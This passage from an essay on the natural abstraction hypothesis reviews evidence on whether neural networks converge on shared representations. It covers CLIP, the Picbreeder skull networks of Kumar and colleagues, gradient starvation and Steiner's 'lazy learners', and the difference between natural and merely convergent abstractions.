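In experiments, the training objective affected how similar networks' representations were. CLIP, a vision model that learns to match pictures with text, had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did, and they became less similar after further training to classify images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies convergence in networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. Their task is closer to predicting one part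 of the world from another, the setting in which minimal representations and natural latents coincide.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence as models grow:

- Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.
- Larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

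The first resembles the theorems about agents with many goals, which limit what a network can forget but not how it encodes what it keeps. The last is closest to Wentworth's mechanism, since weight decay and other pressures towards simplicity can also favour broad minima. But larger models usually also have more data and more varied training, so a correlation between ability and similarity can't show which of the three is responsible. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to imitate human performance, and that available hardware favours certain designs, so the models people build may be more alike than the full range of models that could work.

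*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports that wider networks had more similar representations on artificial data. It also found networks that classified small photographs about equally well but had very different representations. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. The example is extreme because these networks had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, but it shows that networks with similar performance on the same data can differ even in which classes they place next to each other.

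Architecture and the form of the input matter too. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses image classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained on several copies of each picture at different resolutions, requiring the answers to agree. Ordinary classifiers can mistake an apple for a toaster after changes that people barely notice. To make the new classifiers label a cloud as a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and reuse the white of the cloud as snow. So the same kind of data led to more human-like concepts only with an extra constraint.

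### What would single out breadth or robustness

To show that breadth causes convergence, an experimenter would have to vary the flatness of the minima while keeping the data, architecture, objective and test accuracy fixed, then compare networks trained from different random starting points. Networks in flatter minima should be more alike on a corrected similarity measure if breadth is the cause, and no more alike if shared data or a shared objective is enough.

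Nobody appears to have published such a study. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) comes near it by investigating why averaging the weights of two separately trained networks sometimes loses little performance, particularly when the networks are wide. The paper concludes that flatness alone can't explain this, although a flat region might contain both networks and everything between them. Moving one network's weights toward the other network affected its internal activity quite differently from moving them the same distance in a random direction. This is only indirect evidence against breadth as the cause of convergence, because the paper concerns averaging weights rather than sharing concepts.

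Robustness has more direct support. In several experiments, image networks became more similar as adversarial training made them more robust. Those experiments didn't test whether the shared features were natural abstractions. A better test would use artificial data with a known natural latent, such as the bars in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's grids. It would also include a control task whose answer depends on something with no wider relevance, such as the seventeenth flip of a coin. If flatness or robustness made networks equally similar on both tasks, it would cause convergence without favouring natural abstractions. Premise 6 requires the networks to retain the natural latent even when the training task doesn't require all of it.

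### One skull, two networks

The strongest evidence against expecting good performance to produce good representations comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures that were generated by networks. The site showed a user 15 pictures, the user chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to produce the next 15. Users could also continue from pictures that others had published. The site set no target, and people followed whatever interested them.

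Each picture has its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. We can draw any hidden unit's activity the same way, which gives a complete view of what that unit does.

Kumar and colleagues took three user-bred networks that generate pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each one into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. Then they gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The skull generated by the trained network looked identical to the original.

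Inside the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and particular units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained one, the hidden units showed a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides became symmetrical only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation fractured, because the network computes one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. They call the ideal opposite a unified factored representation.

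Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually broke the symmetry and smeared the picture. They chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and released the complete set.

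Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network had the same features as the evolved one, only mixed across its units by a rotation. They changed the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation of the layer. These changes still altered the evolved network's skull in recognisable ways and distorted the trained network's. The trained network's main directions of variation were only slightly more orderly than its single units. Networks trained with the more common units that replace negative numbers with zero also had fractured representations.

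This is good evidence for premise 1 outside hand-built examples. It is also evidence against the idea that ordinary training makes the rest of the conjecture hold without further conditions.

### How far the result generalises

Kumar and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the effect of broad minima. They trained on all 65,536 pixels at every step, so there was no noise from random batches, and their training details don't mention weight decay. Two of the usual reasons to expect a broad minimum were therefore missing. They also didn't measure the flatness of either the evolved network or the trained one. Changing weights and looking at the resulting images doesn't measure flatness, because a change that opens the skull's mouth raises the pixel error, as does one that smears the picture. The evolved network's image changes in more meaningful ways, but its minimum could be broader or narrower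 than the trained network's.

A single picture also contains little evidence about which features can vary independently. One picture of a skull doesn't show that the mouth could open while the eyes stay still, so we shouldn't expect a learner to give the mouth its own unit. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether the representations become unified. The failure to represent symmetry is harder to explain this way, because nearly every pixel has a close match on the other side, yet gradient descent didn't use this regularity internally.

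The experiment also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, so the fixed goal may be the problem. This agrees with the simulations in which changing goals produced modules, but Wentworth's conjecture is meant to cover selection for a fixed objective too.

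Human taste is another possible cause, since users may have favoured networks whose pictures varied in ways they found meaningful. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tests part of this idea with a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its weights didn't correspond neatly to features like eyes and mouths. Architecture also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of task, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

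For larger networks, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behavioural evidence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Such errors suggest that a network uses separate procedures for the same task. Their disappearance doesn't prove that the procedures merged, because a network can answer correctly on every input and still be fractured.

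Their more useful example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, but the network updated that state with many local rules, each covering a particular arrangement of pieces. A network can therefore contain the right summary of its world but compute it with many separate rules. That would satisfy premise 6 as a claim about representations, even though the network would not have one circuit for each concept.

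The difference may also affect later training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses pairs of networks with identical outputs to study whether their internal organisation changes how well they keep old abilities while learning new ones.

### Lazy learners

In *Take 5*, a forum post on natural abstractions, Charlie Steiner gives a reason to expect gaps in what networks learn. Once a network has found one way to solve a problem, a second way won't improve its score, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn it. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Steiner calls such learners lazy, and expects the abstractions they use to depend strongly on where training starts.

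For example, suppose the right answer is always 1 or −1, and a network with two weights can use two perfectly reliable cues. The first cue is three times the answer and the second equals the answer. Gradient descent from zero ends with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so the first cue provides 90 per cent of the output. The error is then zero, so further training does not make the network rely more on the second cue.

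Networks that rely on different features can still represent the same natural latent, because the redundancy condition requires that any one part of the system be enough to determine it. For example, a network that recognises dogs by their fur and another that recognises them by their ears can both represent "dog" on ordinary pictures, though they will disagree about a furless dog or a fur coat.

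Training for robustness can make the network rely less on a single cue. If training in the example hides each cue independently half the time, average error is lowest when each visible cue contributes two thirds of the right answer, so the network uses both equally. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's intuition that a system that must keep working when it loses individual inputs should track what those inputs share, though the training has to include those losses.

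Steiner distinguishes abstractions that would be useful to many agents from vital ones, without which an agent can't do certain tasks. Training strongly favors learning the vital ones, but Steiner suspects that these are concepts like "discrete object", not "human values". Wentworth replied that he meant something in between. Natural abstractions should be the ones that distributed systems converge on under local selection pressures, which excludes useful structures that a local search can't reach.

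The reply reasonably describes what he hopes to find, but it can't also define "natural" in premise 6. If "natural" just means "what local selection converges on", then the claim that local selection converges on natural abstractions is true by definition. The conditions for a natural latent define the term independently, but a learner might still not represent a natural latent because of laziness.

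### Natural or merely convergent

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* separates the idea that the world supports small summaries useful in many contexts from the idea that many learners converge on the same summaries. Discussions of natural abstractions often combine the two. Similar learners could converge because they share pressures and limitations, whether or not the world singles out those summaries. Even the post's model of convergence, the body shape that sharks and dolphins share, depends on having a backbone. Squid, which lack one, hunt in the same water with very different bodies.

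The post predicts that some abstractions will be shared very widely, because every physical learner has limited resources and benefits from compression. An apple has roughly 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but an observer often needs only its position and momentum. Other abstractions may depend on a learner's size, its senses or its exposure to human language. The hypothesis therefore predicts that convergence will weaken as learners become less alike. Most current evidence comes from networks trained on human data and fits the hypothesis easily.

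The distinction has practical consequences for values. If a language model's concept of goodness matches ours only because it learned from our text under particular training pressures, the two might agree in familiar cases but diverge under strong optimisation, much as the ordinary image classifiers did with apples and toasters.

One commenter objected that the post didn't clearly explain how natural abstractions differ from convergent ones. The commenter thought the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, are close to universal. If those two pressures are enough to produce the same abstractions, there is little difference between natural and convergent abstractions. Wentworth's stronger claim fails if learners also need the same senses, architecture or training data. To test this fairly, future experiments would have to vary those other factors while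 keeping the structure of the environment fixed.

Another commenter pointed out that whether things form a cluster depends on how we measure them, since colours that are close together in one coordinate system can be far apart in another. A reply said that work on natural abstractions uses information theory, which doesn't depend on coordinates. That is true of the definition, but it makes existing measurements harder to use as evidence. The theory of natural latents predicts agreement up to an invertible recoding, which need not preserve neighbours, while the best-supported finding about large models is that they agree on neighbours. High agreement on neighbours is therefore not direct evidence of a shared natural latent, and low agreement doesn't rule one out.
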